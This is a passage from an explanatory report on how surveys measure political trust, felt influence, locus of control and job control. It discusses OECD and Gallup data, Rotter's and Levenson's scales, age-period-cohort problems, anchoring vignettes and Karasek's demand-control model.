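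The global estimates cover only the 89 countries that were democracies for most of the period studied. Between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliaments fell by about 8 percentage points and trust in governments by about 7. Trust in the police rose by more than 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system showed no clear trend. These figures are based on an assumption of steady change. A different method gave a much larger fall for parliaments, from 52.5 to 34.5 percent, so the direction of change is more certain than its size.

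Within a country, trust in parliament, government and parties rises and falls almost together, while trust in the police is nearly unrelated to all three. People in democracies have therefore lost faith in the institutions that are supposed to turn their wishes into decisions, rather than in public authority as a whole. This is what one would expect if they felt less influential. But these institutions may also have lost trust because they make the most divisive decisions and are blamed for recessions. In many Western countries, trust in parliament dropped sharply around the 2008 financial crisis.

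Trust in parliament fell in France, Greece, Italy, Spain and the United States, among others, but rose in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland.

People can trust a government even when they have little influence over it. In Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), the median share of people with confidence in their national government was 62 percent in autocracies and 47 percent in liberal democracies. Some people in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly, but only 47 percent of them expressed confidence in the honesty of their elections, even though it also seems risky to express doubt about elections to an interviewer. Gallup concludes that many may genuinely like governments they know to be autocratic.

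### Trust and having a say

The most useful international survey comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, because it asks the same people about both trust and influence. Its latest edition covered 33 member countries, mostly in autumn 2025. On average, 40 percent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government (6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10), and 43 percent had low or no trust (OECD, *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard*, 2026).

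The OECD's trust survey, like the European Social Survey, asks how far the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does". Thirty-one percent give an answer of 6 or more. *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (OECD, 2026) reports that 69 percent of this group trust the government, compared with 22 percent of those who feel they have no say. This 47-point gap is larger than the gaps by education, age or financial worries, and ranges from 36 points in Chile to 60 in Australia. The gap is smaller, at 27 points, between people who are confident in their own ability to take part in politics and those who aren't, a measure closer to internal efficacy.

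Trust in government is an imperfect measure of felt influence, because many people report one without the other. If 31 of 100 people feel they have a say and 69 percent of those 31 trust the government, about 21 people report both. Since 40 people trust the government in total, the other 19, almost half, apparently trust it without feeling that they have a say. Another 10 feel they have a say but do not report trust. These numbers are approximate because the OECD averages percentages across countries and some respondents choose the neutral answer.

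Felt influence also depends less on party than trust in government does. Among people who voted for a governing party, or would have, 54 percent trust the government and 38 percent feel they have a say. Among everyone else, the figures are 28 and 25 percent. The partisan gap is 26 points for trust and 13 for having a say, which is a good reason to prefer the question about influence.

It is less clear whether feeling heard makes people trust the government. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) found that the two go together even after accounting for how people voted and how much they trust others. But people who like a government for other reasons may also assume it listens to them, and a survey that interviews different people each time can't rule this out. In most countries, the survey also had the same weakness as opt-in panels, because it used online quota samples, in which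 the pollster recruits volunteers until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex.

In Greece, the causes are hard to separate. The share of Greeks who tended to trust their government fell from over 50 percent in 2004 to 7 percent in 2012. The economy was collapsing, and unemployment eventually peaked at 27 percent. Trust rose in 2015 with a new government that had promised to end austerity, but this government then accepted another bailout that required it. Greeks had good reason to think that their votes counted for less than their creditors' demands and to be angry about losing their jobs, and both would have lowered their trust.

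### When distrust is a sound judgement

In *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, Stoker, Jennings and Norris question the common view among researchers that falling trust is a problem to fix. Norris developed the argument in her book *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022). Whether trust is good depends on whether the government deserves it, so people can be wrong to trust a government that deceives them or to distrust one that is honest and competent. In 1964, when 77 percent of Americans trusted Washington, the Johnson administration was misleading them about Vietnam, so at least some of the later fall in trust was a correction.

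In the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), Jennings says that support for democratic ideals remains high, so if citizens distrust the way politicians practise democracy, the remedy may be more democracy. On this view, distrust can be a demand for influence. Trust can also fall without any change in people's actual influence, when they learn how little they had all along.

### Which series bear on influence

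Of these questions, only the OECD's item on having a say measures felt influence directly, and it belongs with external efficacy. Trust in parliaments, governments and parties is the next best evidence, if researchers follow it over decades and check whether it also falls among supporters of the governing party. The standard American question is useful only with the same check. Gallup's rating of the presidency is close to an approval rating, and its average across institutions mixes approval with reactions to scandals, the economy and the pandemic.

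A fall in trust would be more worrying if it appeared among supporters of both winning and losing parties, had no recession or scandal to explain it, and coincided with a fall in the share of people who feel they have a say. The OECD data do not show this pattern so far. In the countries with comparable figures for 2021, 2023 and 2025, average trust was 43, 41 and 43 percent, and the share who felt they had a say was 31, 31 and 32 percent.

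## Locus of control and mastery across generations

People who think the government ignores them may still feel in control of their own lives. Psychologists have measured this feeling for decades, mostly as locus of control or mastery. A well-known analysis concluded that it declined considerably among young Americans between 1960 and 2002, but other data suggest little or no decline. The disagreement comes partly from the survey questions.

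### Three scales and how to score them

Julian Rotter published his Internal-External scale in 1966. It has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents pick the one in each pair that they believe more. Six pairs are fillers that disguise the scale's purpose. Each of the other 23 contains an internal statement and an external one, and the score is the number of external choices, from 0 to 23. One internal statement is that people get the respect they deserve in the long run. The external statement paired with it, in UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)*, is that a person's worth "often passes unrecognized no matter how hard he tries".

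The forced choice prevents acquiescence, because nobody can agree with both statements. But someone who barely prefers the external statement counts the same as someone who is certain of it.

In the early 1970s Hanna Levenson objected that Rotter's scale doesn't distinguish between chance and powerful others. A worker who thinks the manager decides promotions can try to please the manager or organise against him, but a worker who thinks promotions are random can't do much about them. Levenson wrote separate sets of eight statements about internal control, powerful others and chance. Respondents rate each statement from −3 to +3, and the score for each set is the sum of its ratings plus 24, which gives a range of 0 to 48. A person can score high on both internal control and powerful others, which is impossible on Rotter's scale.

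Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler's 1978 mastery scale has seven statements about the respondent's own life. Five are negative, such as feeling pushed around in life, and two are positive, such as one's future depending mostly on oneself. In HILDA, a household panel that surveys more than 17,000 Australians a year, respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers subtract the answers to negative statements from 8, so that a higher score means more control. Someone who answers 2 to all five negative statements and 6 to both positive ones scores 42 out of 49.

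*Locus of control, self-control, and health outcomes*, which uses the HILDA data, notes that economists commonly treat this mastery scale as a measure of locus of control. Two findings about "locus of control" may therefore come from quite different survey questions. Many other scales exist, and the compilation *28 measures of locus of control* (2022) includes separate ones for diabetes, headaches and oral health.

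### External answers that are true

*Generational differences in psychological traits and their impact on the workplace* (Twenge and Campbell, 2008) quotes one of Rotter's statements expressing an external locus of control, that the world "is run by the few people in power". A respondent who picks it may simply be giving her view, possibly a correct one, of how power is distributed, although psychologists often treat an external locus of control as an unhealthy personality trait.

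Lao (1970), in *Internal-External Control and Competent and Innovative Behavior Among Negro College Students*, studied 1,493 men at ten Black colleges in the Deep South. She separated beliefs about control over one's own life from beliefs about whether Black Americans' disadvantages came from their own failings or from discrimination. The two sets of beliefs were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). Students who felt more personal control had better grades and were more certain they would finish college. Students who blamed discrimination, an external but accurate explanation, were more involved in civil rights activities and more inclined towards collective action.

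Even answers about control over one's own life may be accurate. People of higher social class tend to report more personal control in surveys, and *Effect of social class on personal control beliefs* (John et al., 2023) treats this as a difference in personality. But a person with savings can leave a bad job or move away from a bad landlord, so she may report more control because she has more.

### The shift that Twenge found

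Twenge, Zhang and Im (2004), in *It's Beyond My Control*, examined whether young Americans' locus of control had changed since 1960. Nobody had given Rotter's scale to a national sample every year, so they used cross-temporal meta-analysis, which compares average scores from students who filled in the same questionnaire at about the same age but in different years. They took these scores from earlier research, mainly dissertations, covering 97 samples of college students (18,310 people) and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14 (6,554 people).

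The method treats each sample as one point on a graph, with the year on one axis and the average score on the other. A regression finds the straight line that best fits the points, usually giving larger samples more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line rises by 0.08 points a year on Rotter's scale, or 3.36 points over 42 years. Researchers judge the size of this shift by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores differ. If the standard deviation is 4.2 points, the shift is 3.36 / 4.2 = 0.8 standard deviations.

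Twenge and colleagues found a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations towards external control, among both college students and children. The average student in 2002 was more external than 80 percent of students in the early 1960s. They attributed this to growing alienation, meaning more cynicism, more individualism and a stronger self-serving bias, in which people take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. Their data fit this explanation but hardly test it, because average control scores do not show why people chose their answers.

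Critics of the method have objected that it can exaggerate change by ignoring the spread between individuals. If all the sample averages lay exactly on a rising line, the correlation between average and year would be perfect, even if individuals differed enormously within each year. The objection is fair for that correlation, but much less so for the 0.8 figure, which is measured against differences between individuals. Even a difference of 0.8 leaves considerable overlap between the two generations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student from 2002 would be more external than a random student from the early 1960s about 71 percent of the time. Twenge and colleagues estimated that birth cohort or time period explained 14 percent of the variation.

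A more serious problem is that the samples are convenience samples, made up of whichever students a researcher could easily recruit, and the student population changed as college became more common. That change could have produced some of the rise in external control. Twenge and Campbell make a similar argument themselves when they suggest that a growing share of Asian students explains why narcissism had not risen at the University of California.

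The growth in college attendance probably didn't produce the whole shift. If half the students of 2002 were people who would not have gone to college in 1960, they would have to be a huge 1.6 standard deviations more external than the other half to account for all of it. The children's samples also point to a real change, because nearly all American children of that age went to school throughout the period. But the topics of dissertations may have changed. If psychologists became more interested in children with problems, the averages would have become more external without any change in the typical child.

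### What high-school seniors said

Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan avoided most of these sampling problems in *Rethinking "Generation Me"* (2010) by using Monitoring the Future, which surveys a large national sample of American high-school seniors every year. They found little evidence of meaningful change in locus of control among 477,380 seniors between 1976 and 2006, although later seniors were more cynical and less trusting.

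The two studies cover different periods, so both could be right if most of the shift happened before 1976. But Twenge and Campbell say that studies of this kind mostly find steady change. At a steady rate, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations over 42 years would be about 0.5 between 1976 and 2002, which a survey of this size would easily have detected. So either the change came early, or the samples or questions explain the difference.

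The wording of Rotter's questions probably explains some of the shift toward external scores. The encyclopedia entry *Locus of Control* describes factor analyses in which his items form two clusters, one about mastery and one about citizens' influence on political institutions. Five of the 23 scored pairs concern politics, war or world affairs. A student who became more cynical about politicians would get a more external score even if she felt as much in control of her own life as before.

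This effect can explain only part of the shift. Even if external answers to all five political pairs had risen by 30 percentage points, a bigger change than the fall in the ANES efficacy index between 1952 and 2000, the average score would have risen by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 4.2 points, that is 0.36 standard deviations, less than half of the shift. The effect also can't explain the result for children, because their questionnaires are mostly about parents, school and luck.

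For the period after 1976, the survey of high-school seniors deserves more weight because it used consistent sampling and the same questions throughout. But it excludes students who had dropped out, and it can't show what happened in the 1960s.

### Age, period and cohort

Even if the shift in Twenge's data was real, it would be a generational difference only if it was a cohort effect, meaning that people born later differ for life from those born earlier. Average scores can also change because people change as they get older (an age effect) or because events change everyone at the same time (a period effect).

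The difficulty is that birth year equals survey year minus age. Anyone who knows two of these knows the third, so no sample, however large, can vary one while holding the other two constant. In a simple model with straight-line effects, where *a* is age, *p* the survey year and *c* the birth year,

score = constant + α*a* + β*p* + γ*c*.

Now add any number *k* to the age slope α and the cohort slope γ, and subtract it from the period slope β. The predicted score changes by

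*ka* − *kp* + *kc* = *k*(*a* − *p* + *c*),

which is always zero because *c* = *p* − *a*. The new slopes fit every answer exactly as well as the old ones, and data alone can't show which are right.

Suppose that each year's 20-year-olds are 0.02 standard deviations more external than the last, roughly the rate in Twenge's data, and that members of a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, become 0.01 more external each year. Three different explanations would predict identical answers. If events have no effect, people become 0.01 more external with each year of age, and each birth year is 0.02 more external than the one before. If generations don't differ, events make everyone 0.02 more external each year, while ageing makes them 0.01 less external. If ageing has no effect, events and birth year contribute 0.01 each.

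| Comparison | Held constant | What the yearly difference measures | Assumption behind a generational claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the same age in different years, as in Twenge and colleagues | Age | β + γ | Events have no lasting trend effect |
| The same people over time | Birth year | α + β | Another source must supply the age or period slope, and a comparison across birth years |
| People of different ages in one year | Survey year | α − γ | Ageing has no effect |

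Twenge and Campbell argue that comparing people of the same age reveals generational effects. This comparison rules out effects of age, but a sample of students can't distinguish a generational effect from a period effect that also changed the views of 50-year-olds. The 2004 abstract uses the more careful phrase "birth cohort/time period". Monitoring the Future has the same limitation, so its flat trend could in principle hide period and cohort effects that cancel out.

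A survey conducted only once cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth year. *Characterizing the childhood roots of adult sense of mastery across 22 countries* correctly lists "year of birth/age" as a single predictor, because in one survey year the two are the same information. If older people report more mastery, they may have gained it with age or had it all their lives.

Researchers can learn more from changes that don't follow a straight line. If perceived control dropped at every age in one year and recovered two years later, an event would be the obvious explanation, since neither ageing nor birth year could produce that pattern.

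### Evidence from people followed over time

In the late 1960s researchers began following two groups of American women and two of men, and gave them a short version of Rotter's scale three times over seven or eight years. The four groups scored similarly at first, but by 1976 to 1978 both groups of women had become substantially more external, while the men had hardly changed. Birth year can't explain the change, because the same people were tested each time, nor can ageing alone, because the men aged too. The researchers suggested that women had become more aware of the external constraints on them. Women's legal rights were expanding in the same years, so women may have felt less in control even though their actual control was increasing.

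More recent panels show mixed results. In *Aging-Related Changes in Daily Stressor Control and General Perceived Control*, Cerino, Charles and colleagues (2022) analysed 2,021 Americans, aged about 56 on average, who reported on eight consecutive days how much control they had over arguments and over problems at work and at home. Their reported control over these stressors declined between about 2008 and 2017, mainly for problems at home. They had also aged by about ten years, so aging, rather than changes in society, may explain the decline.

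*Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* found that sense of control generally declined with age, yet was higher among its participants in 2018 than in 2006. It speculatively attributes the rise to socioeconomic development. The average could also have risen because people with little sense of control died earlier, even if nobody's sense of control increased.

Dropout is also a problem in MIDUS, the main American panel on health and well-being in midlife. According to *Patterns of Perceived Control That Buffer Against Cognitive Decline*, MIDUS started with 7,108 people in 1995 and had 3,294 left in 2013. Poor health can weaken people's sense of control and also make them drop out, so the average among those who remain is probably too high. MIDUS researchers score mastery and perceived constraints separately because constraints tend to increase with age while mastery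 is more stable.

HILDA and the German Socio-Economic Panel could also help, since both include repeated questions about control. Researchers have mostly used these data for other purposes, such as predicting health or, in *Personality growth after relationship losses*, studying how people change around a divorce or a partner's death. To show a trend up to 2025 or 2026, researchers would have to compare new respondents with earlier respondents of the same age, using identical questions. The panel results on Americans and older adults described here end in 2018. *A Nation Veering off Course* (Chamberlin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that perceived control was low worldwide during the pandemic, which is some evidence of a more recent period effect.

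### Personal control when politics seems out of reach

The case for a large generational decline in perceived control is therefore weak. American students' scores on Rotter's scale probably did become more external after 1960, but nobody has shown that the shift was a difference between generations, or that it continued among young people after the mid-1970s. The question is open for the years since 2018.

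Better evidence shows that people can lose faith in politics while their sense of personal control stays steady. Among Lao's students, the two kinds of belief were almost independent, and the high-school seniors became more cynical and less trusting with little change in locus of control. People get most of their evidence about personal control from daily life, where they can usually still choose their friends, finish a course or fix the car. So a steady mastery score is poor evidence that people have kept their influence over society.

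The separation has limits, because political decisions affect daily life. Chamberlin and colleagues surveyed 7,215 Americans from opt-in panels in 2025 and found that those who felt they had lost political say tended to report worse well-being and less effective coping, after accounting for party and vote. A single survey can't show which came first, and unhappy people may be more pessimistic about politics. But if a government cuts someone's disability benefits, she could lose confidence in both her political influence and her ability to run her own life.

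## Comparing life-control questions across countries

Most research on locus of control and mastery comes from the United States and a few other rich countries. Two international polls include a simpler question about control over one's life and cover many more countries, including some where people cannot vote the government out.

The World Values Survey, which academics have run in waves since the early 1980s, tells respondents that some people feel entirely free to run their lives and others feel that their actions change nothing. Respondents then rate from 1 to 10 "how much freedom of choice and control" they feel they have over how their lives turn out. In the sixth wave (2010 to 2014), the 88,117 valid answers in IHSN's data catalogue entry *How much freedom of choice and control over own life (V55)* average about 7.1. Forty-seven percent of respondents chose 8 or higher, and fewer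 than 3 percent chose 1.

These pooled answers are neither a world average nor part of a trend. The answers that IHSN lists for the first wave average 6.9, but that wave covered far fewer countries. The scale's labels have also changed. In IHSN's *Freedom of choice about control over life (V66)*, from the third wave, they run from "none at all" to "a great deal", but by the sixth wave they ran from "no choice at all" to "a great deal of choice". The new labels leave out control, which differs from choice because a farmer, for example, may be free to plant any crop and still depend on the weather.

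The Gallup World Poll asks only whether people are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. According to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026), 82 percent were satisfied in the median country in 2025, up from 71 percent in 2006 and 65 percent in 2008. Changes in which countries were surveyed don't fully explain the rise, because among the 108 countries Gallup surveyed in both 2006 and 2025, satisfaction rose by at least ten points in 54 and fell by at least ten points in only eight.

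Satisfaction rose most in formerly communist Europe, led by Kosovo (54 points) and Albania (42). It fell by 16 points in the United States, 15 in France, 13 in the United Kingdom and 10 in Canada, from an average near 90 percent in 2006. The steepest fall was in Greece, by 22 points to 48 percent. More than 90 percent are satisfied in Cambodia, Vietnam, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, although Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives all four very low scores and Greece a high one.

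Freedom House also finds that freedom has declined worldwide over these two decades. Both results could be right, because Gallup asks about daily life. A shopkeeper in Hanoi may be free to change her trade and move to another city but have no say in who governs. Satisfaction with freedom also correlates closely with how people feel about their household finances, which may explain much of the Greek figure. But any explanation of why Vietnamese people feel freer than Greeks first requires some reason to believe that the difference is real.

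### What a gap between two countries contains

Researchers who study measurement describe a survey answer with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × true level + error.

The true level is how much control a person really believes she has. The loading is how many points her answer rises when the true level rises by one. The intercept is the average answer of people whose true level is zero. It is higher in a country where people give higher answers for reasons unrelated to control, such as a habit of not complaining to strangers. The error covers chance influences such as a bad mood, which mostly cancel out in a large sample.

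If two countries have the same loading, then

difference in averages = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in true levels.

Suppose the loading is 1 in both countries. The first country has an intercept of 2 and a true level of 6, so its average is 8. The second has an intercept of 0.5 and a true level of 6.5, so its average is 7. The second country ranks lower in the survey even though its people feel more in control.

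Health surveys have produced reversals of this kind. King and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's observation that Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which has very poor medical facilities, has one of the lowest rates. Americans report even higher rates of the same diseases than people in Kerala.

Measurement invariance comes in degrees, depending on which parts of the model are the same in every group.

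| Degree | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together as measures of one thing | Little beyond the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Changes, and relationships such as the one between control and income |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages |

Nobody can test any of this with a single question. For each country, the survey gives two numbers, the average answer and the spread of the answers, but the model has five unknowns: the intercept, the loading, the average and spread of the true level, and the spread of the error. Many combinations of values for these unknowns therefore fit the data equally well.

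When a survey asks several questions about control, researchers can check whether one gives a different result from the others. If Chileans scored half a point above Peruvians on three questions and a point below them on a fourth, something would probably be wrong with the fourth. But if people in one country habitually give higher answers to every question by the same amount, their answers look the same as if they really felt more in control, even on a long questionnaire.

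### Translation, extreme answers and fear

A survey question can change meaning across countries even when every word is translated correctly. When King and colleagues were developing health questions, they considered describing a person who could run 20 kilometres. Some people who tried out the question in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be odd or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five. Cultural groups also differ in what they understand by "household member" and "chest pain" (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015, *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*). In life-control questions, "freedom" and "control" are probably no easier to compare.

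People also differ in how often they choose the end points of a scale regardless of the question, a habit called extreme responding. In the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, 18 percent of the answers were 10 and only 10 percent were 9, which suggests that some people favored the end point. Because most people answer above the middle, this habit raises the average. If 100 people would all have said 8 but 30 of them say 10 instead, the average rises to 8.6. Researchers can avoid this distortion by reporting the share who answer 8 or higher. Gallup's question has no end points, but a small difference in how readily people answer positively can still change the percentage a lot if many are close to undecided.

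The effect of fear is harder to measure. Gallup suggests that people in highly restricted countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. *Not much of a free world. But at least optimistic*, from Gallup International, a separate polling organisation, remarks that people sometimes call freedom sufficient where it is most absent. But a question about one's own life seems less dangerous than one about the government, and people in autocracies were willing to tell Gallup that they doubted the honesty of their elections. Fear probably raises some of the 90 percent figures, but nobody knows by how much.

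### Five people without clean water

King and colleagues compared political say in China and Mexico using anchoring vignettes about five people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will apparently win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition to the parties. Jane thinks voting for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could help but have put industrial development first. Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

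Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then rated the five invented people on the same scale. The simplest correction replaces each respondent's self-rating with its position relative to her ratings of the people in the vignettes. Here is an invented example with two vignettes.

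| Respondent | Own rating | Rating of the person with less say | Rating of the person with more say | Position | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | Between the two | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | Above both | 5 |

The corrected score runs from 1 (below both people) to 5 (above both), with 2 and 4 for respondents level with one of them. A rated herself higher than B rated himself, but she thinks she has less say than the second person, while he thinks he has more. If both understood the vignettes in the same way, B believes he has more say than A believes she has.

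With five vignettes, there are eleven possible positions. Ties can make a respondent's position uncertain. With two vignettes, for example, someone who rates herself and both vignette characters 3 could have any corrected score from 2 to 4. Researchers also treat vignettes rated in the wrong order as ties. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, a study of refugees, found vignettes in the wrong order in about 30 percent of its data, but the correction still improved the results of its invariance tests.

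In June 2002, World Health Organization interviewers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones how much political say they had. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, but correcting the answers with anchoring vignettes reversed that order. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses, the vignette character with the least say. In a statistical model that King and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education, Chinese respondents scored 0.67 standard deviations above Mexican respondents before the correction and 0.36 below them after it. Chinese respondents were more likely to describe as "little say" a level of influence that Mexican respondents would call none.

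The result is striking, but it comes from pilot surveys, and the vignettes are mostly about elections. A Chinese villager who gets a well repaired because her cousin knows an official has some political influence of a kind the vignettes don't cover. Chinese respondents would also have had to imagine an opposition candidate winning an election, whereas Mexicans had voted the ruling party out of office two years earlier. King and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one dimension of political efficacy.

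The better evidence for correcting survey answers with vignettes concerns eyesight. A survey asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had in recognising someone they knew across the road, and the uncorrected answers showed almost no difference between the countries. A random half of the respondents also took an eye test, in which the Slovaks did clearly better. After correction with vignettes about people with good and bad eyesight, the survey answers also showed better eyesight in Slovakia. There is no similar test of how much say people have in politics, so corrected answers about political say can't be checked in this way.

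Lower standards could also explain some of the approval authoritarian governments receive. In *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments*, Zhou (2024) gave vignettes to people in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States, and found that people in authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards to political trust and government responsiveness. A second survey compared Beijing with Taipei, which share a language and much of their culture. Zhou concluded that fast economic growth, rather than authoritarian rule, probably lowered the standards. If so, correcting for different standards may matter in fast-growing democracies too.

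### Two assumptions and how they fared

The method assumes response consistency: people judge themselves by the same standards they apply to the people in the vignettes. Suppose that B, in the example above, rates himself more generously than he rates strangers and would have given anyone else in his position a 1. He then ranks equal to the first person in the vignettes, and his corrected score should be 2 instead of 5. Fear of answering frankly would also violate this assumption, since a respondent has less reason to lie about Moses than about herself. In the Chinese case, such fear would probably have made the correction too small.

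The method also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that all respondents think a vignette describes the same level of what the survey measures. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a doctor once a year. Respondents in a rich country may take this as a sensible check-up, while those in a poor country may take it as a sign of illness.

Early studies tested vignette equivalence by checking whether respondents put the vignettes in the expected order. This is a weak test, because two groups can agree that Alison has more say than Moses but disagree about how much more. *Slipping Anchor* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell, 2011) used a stricter test, checking whether the perceived distance between any two vignettes was the same in every group, as it should be if everyone understands them alike. It also tested response consistency, the assumption that people judge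 themselves and the vignettes by the same standards. It used objective measures of health to work out the standards people applied to themselves, then compared these with the standards they applied to the vignettes. Among older people in England, the tests rejected both assumptions for physical and mental functioning, although a more lenient test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

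Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, ran similar tests on people over 50 at eight sites in Africa and Asia. On average, respondents at every site put the mobility vignettes in the intended order. But the stricter test rejected vignette equivalence between countries, both for mobility and for memory and learning. Results were better within countries, and the mobility vignettes passed in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India. Response consistency failed everywhere they could test it, but they had objective measures at only three sites and for fewer than 400 people.

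In large samples, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. About 9,400 people rated the mobility vignettes, and when Hirve and colleagues plotted the estimated positions, they saw only minimal differences between sites. However, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tested World Health Organization vignettes on 52,388 people in ten countries and found substantial violations of vignette equivalence, both between countries and between richer and poorer groups. Their results for response consistency were encouraging, but they concluded that these vignettes do not make people's health ratings comparable.

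Vignette correction sometimes produces results that are obviously wrong. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) describes earlier research in which older Americans apparently judged the people in the vignettes as if they were younger than themselves. After correction, health seemed not to decline with age. That error was easy to spot because health is known to decline with age, but an equally large error in corrected scores for political say might go unnoticed.

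Nearly all the strict tests of response consistency concern health. Researchers have no objective measure of how much say people believe they have, so they usually judge response consistency by whether the corrected results look plausible. The reversal between China and Mexico clearly does. But if researchers trust the method only when it agrees with what they already know, it is of limited help with Greece and Vietnam, where they don't know the answer.

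### Changes, rankings and levels

Changes within a country are the safest comparison. If the intercept and loading stay constant, the intercept drops out:

(intercept + loading × later level) − (intercept + loading × earlier level) = loading × change in level.

A national habit of polite answers can therefore bias every year's result without biasing the trend. Outside evidence can help confirm that a change is real. In 2007, 85 percent of American women were satisfied with their freedom, about the same as in the top 20 countries. Gallup reports that by 2024 the United States was among the bottom 20 countries on this measure for women. An index of women's civil rights from V-Dem, a research project that relies heavily on expert ratings, also fell after 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The experts and the respondents may have been reacting to the same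 news, but a change in how people use the scale is unlikely to explain both declines.

Researchers can compare the direction of change between countries under the same conditions. Comparing the size of the change is harder because it also requires equal loadings. Kosovo's gain of 54 points and Albania's of 42 therefore don't prove that felt freedom grew more in Kosovo. Percentages also can't exceed 100, so a country that starts at 90% can gain only 10 points.

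Ranking countries requires the same scalar invariance as comparing their levels, because a ranking is a list of which averages are higher. A ranking is believable only if the gap between two countries' averages is larger than any likely difference in intercepts, and those differences can be very large. The correction for China and Mexico moved the gap between them by about one standard deviation (0.67 + 0.36). If felt freedom follows a bell curve, a shift that large on a yes-or-no question would raise the Greek figure from 48 to about 84 percent. So most of the gap between Greece and Vietnam could come from a difference in standards, though nobody has shown that it does. Comparisons between groups within one country can have the same problem. Grol-Prokopczyk found that Americans of different racial and ethnic groups rated political efficacy by different standards.

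Levels alone provide very little information. An average of 7 on the World Values Survey scale doesn't mean that people feel 70 percent in control, and 82 percent satisfaction doesn't mean that 82 percent of people have much freedom. Comparing each country with its own past is a better way to look for a loss of influence, and declines are more notable when they occur in several countries together. The parallel declines in the United States, France, Britain and Canada are therefore more informative than Vietnam's place near the top of the list, although worries about money might explain them equally well.

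## Job control under algorithmic management

People's survey answers about control at work should be more accurate than their answers about control over politics, because they see decisions about their own work every day and rarely see a government decide anything. A nurse, for example, knows whether she can choose which patient to visit first. The difference in accuracy shrinks when software makes the decisions, because workers may not know what it decides or by what rules.

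### Demands and control

Much of the research on job control builds on Karasek's (1979) *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, which proposed that work causes mental strain when it combines heavy demands with little freedom to decide how to meet them. A hospital consultant and a telephone operator may be equally busy, but the consultant can rearrange her afternoon, while the operator has to take the next call. Karasek called demanding jobs "active" if workers have a lot of control and "high strain" if they have little. He called undemanding jobs "low strain" if workers have a lot of control and "passive" if they have little.

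Karasek called job control "decision latitude" and measured it with eight items from a 1972 American survey. Four items concern decision authority, asking whether the worker is free in how he works, makes a lot of decisions, takes part in decisions and has a say over what happens. The other four concern skill discretion, asking whether the job requires a high level of skill, learning new things, variety and creativity. Karasek added all eight together because the two sets of answers were correlated (0.48). But a job can require skill without giving the worker control. A radiologist who starts reading scans in an order set by software needs as much skill as before, so the combined score would understate how much authority she has lost.

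Karasek estimated that 43 percent of American men in the most strained tenth of jobs had relatively severe symptoms of depression, against 17 percent in the least strained tenth. In Sweden, the figures were 30 and 11 percent. Men in passive jobs, which combine low demands with little control, were often dissatisfied but didn't have markedly more symptoms of strain. Surveys of stress could therefore miss a loss of control when the job also gets easier, for example because software takes over both the effort and the decisions.

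Later research followed workers' health over many years, especially in the Nordic countries and the British civil service. Summarising this research in *What is Happening to Participation at Work*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report that among people who work under high pressure, those with low control have on average a 30 percent higher risk of cardiac illness than those with high control. Karasek's more specific idea, that control protects people against heavy demands, has less support. His own data gave only moderate evidence that heavy demands and low control do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and the review *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010) describes most later research as inconsistent. Low control may well harm health even if it does no more harm in busy jobs than in quiet ones.

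Karasek also checked whether workers describe their jobs accurately. In Sweden, their reports correlated with occupational experts' ratings at 0.69 in 1968 and 0.64 in 1974. These correlations mainly support the accuracy of workers' reports about skill, because the experts rated how much education an occupation required. Karasek cites an earlier study in which workers and observers agreed more closely on autonomy and variety, at 0.87, but people rather than algorithms managed the jobs in that study.

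### A decline that began before AI

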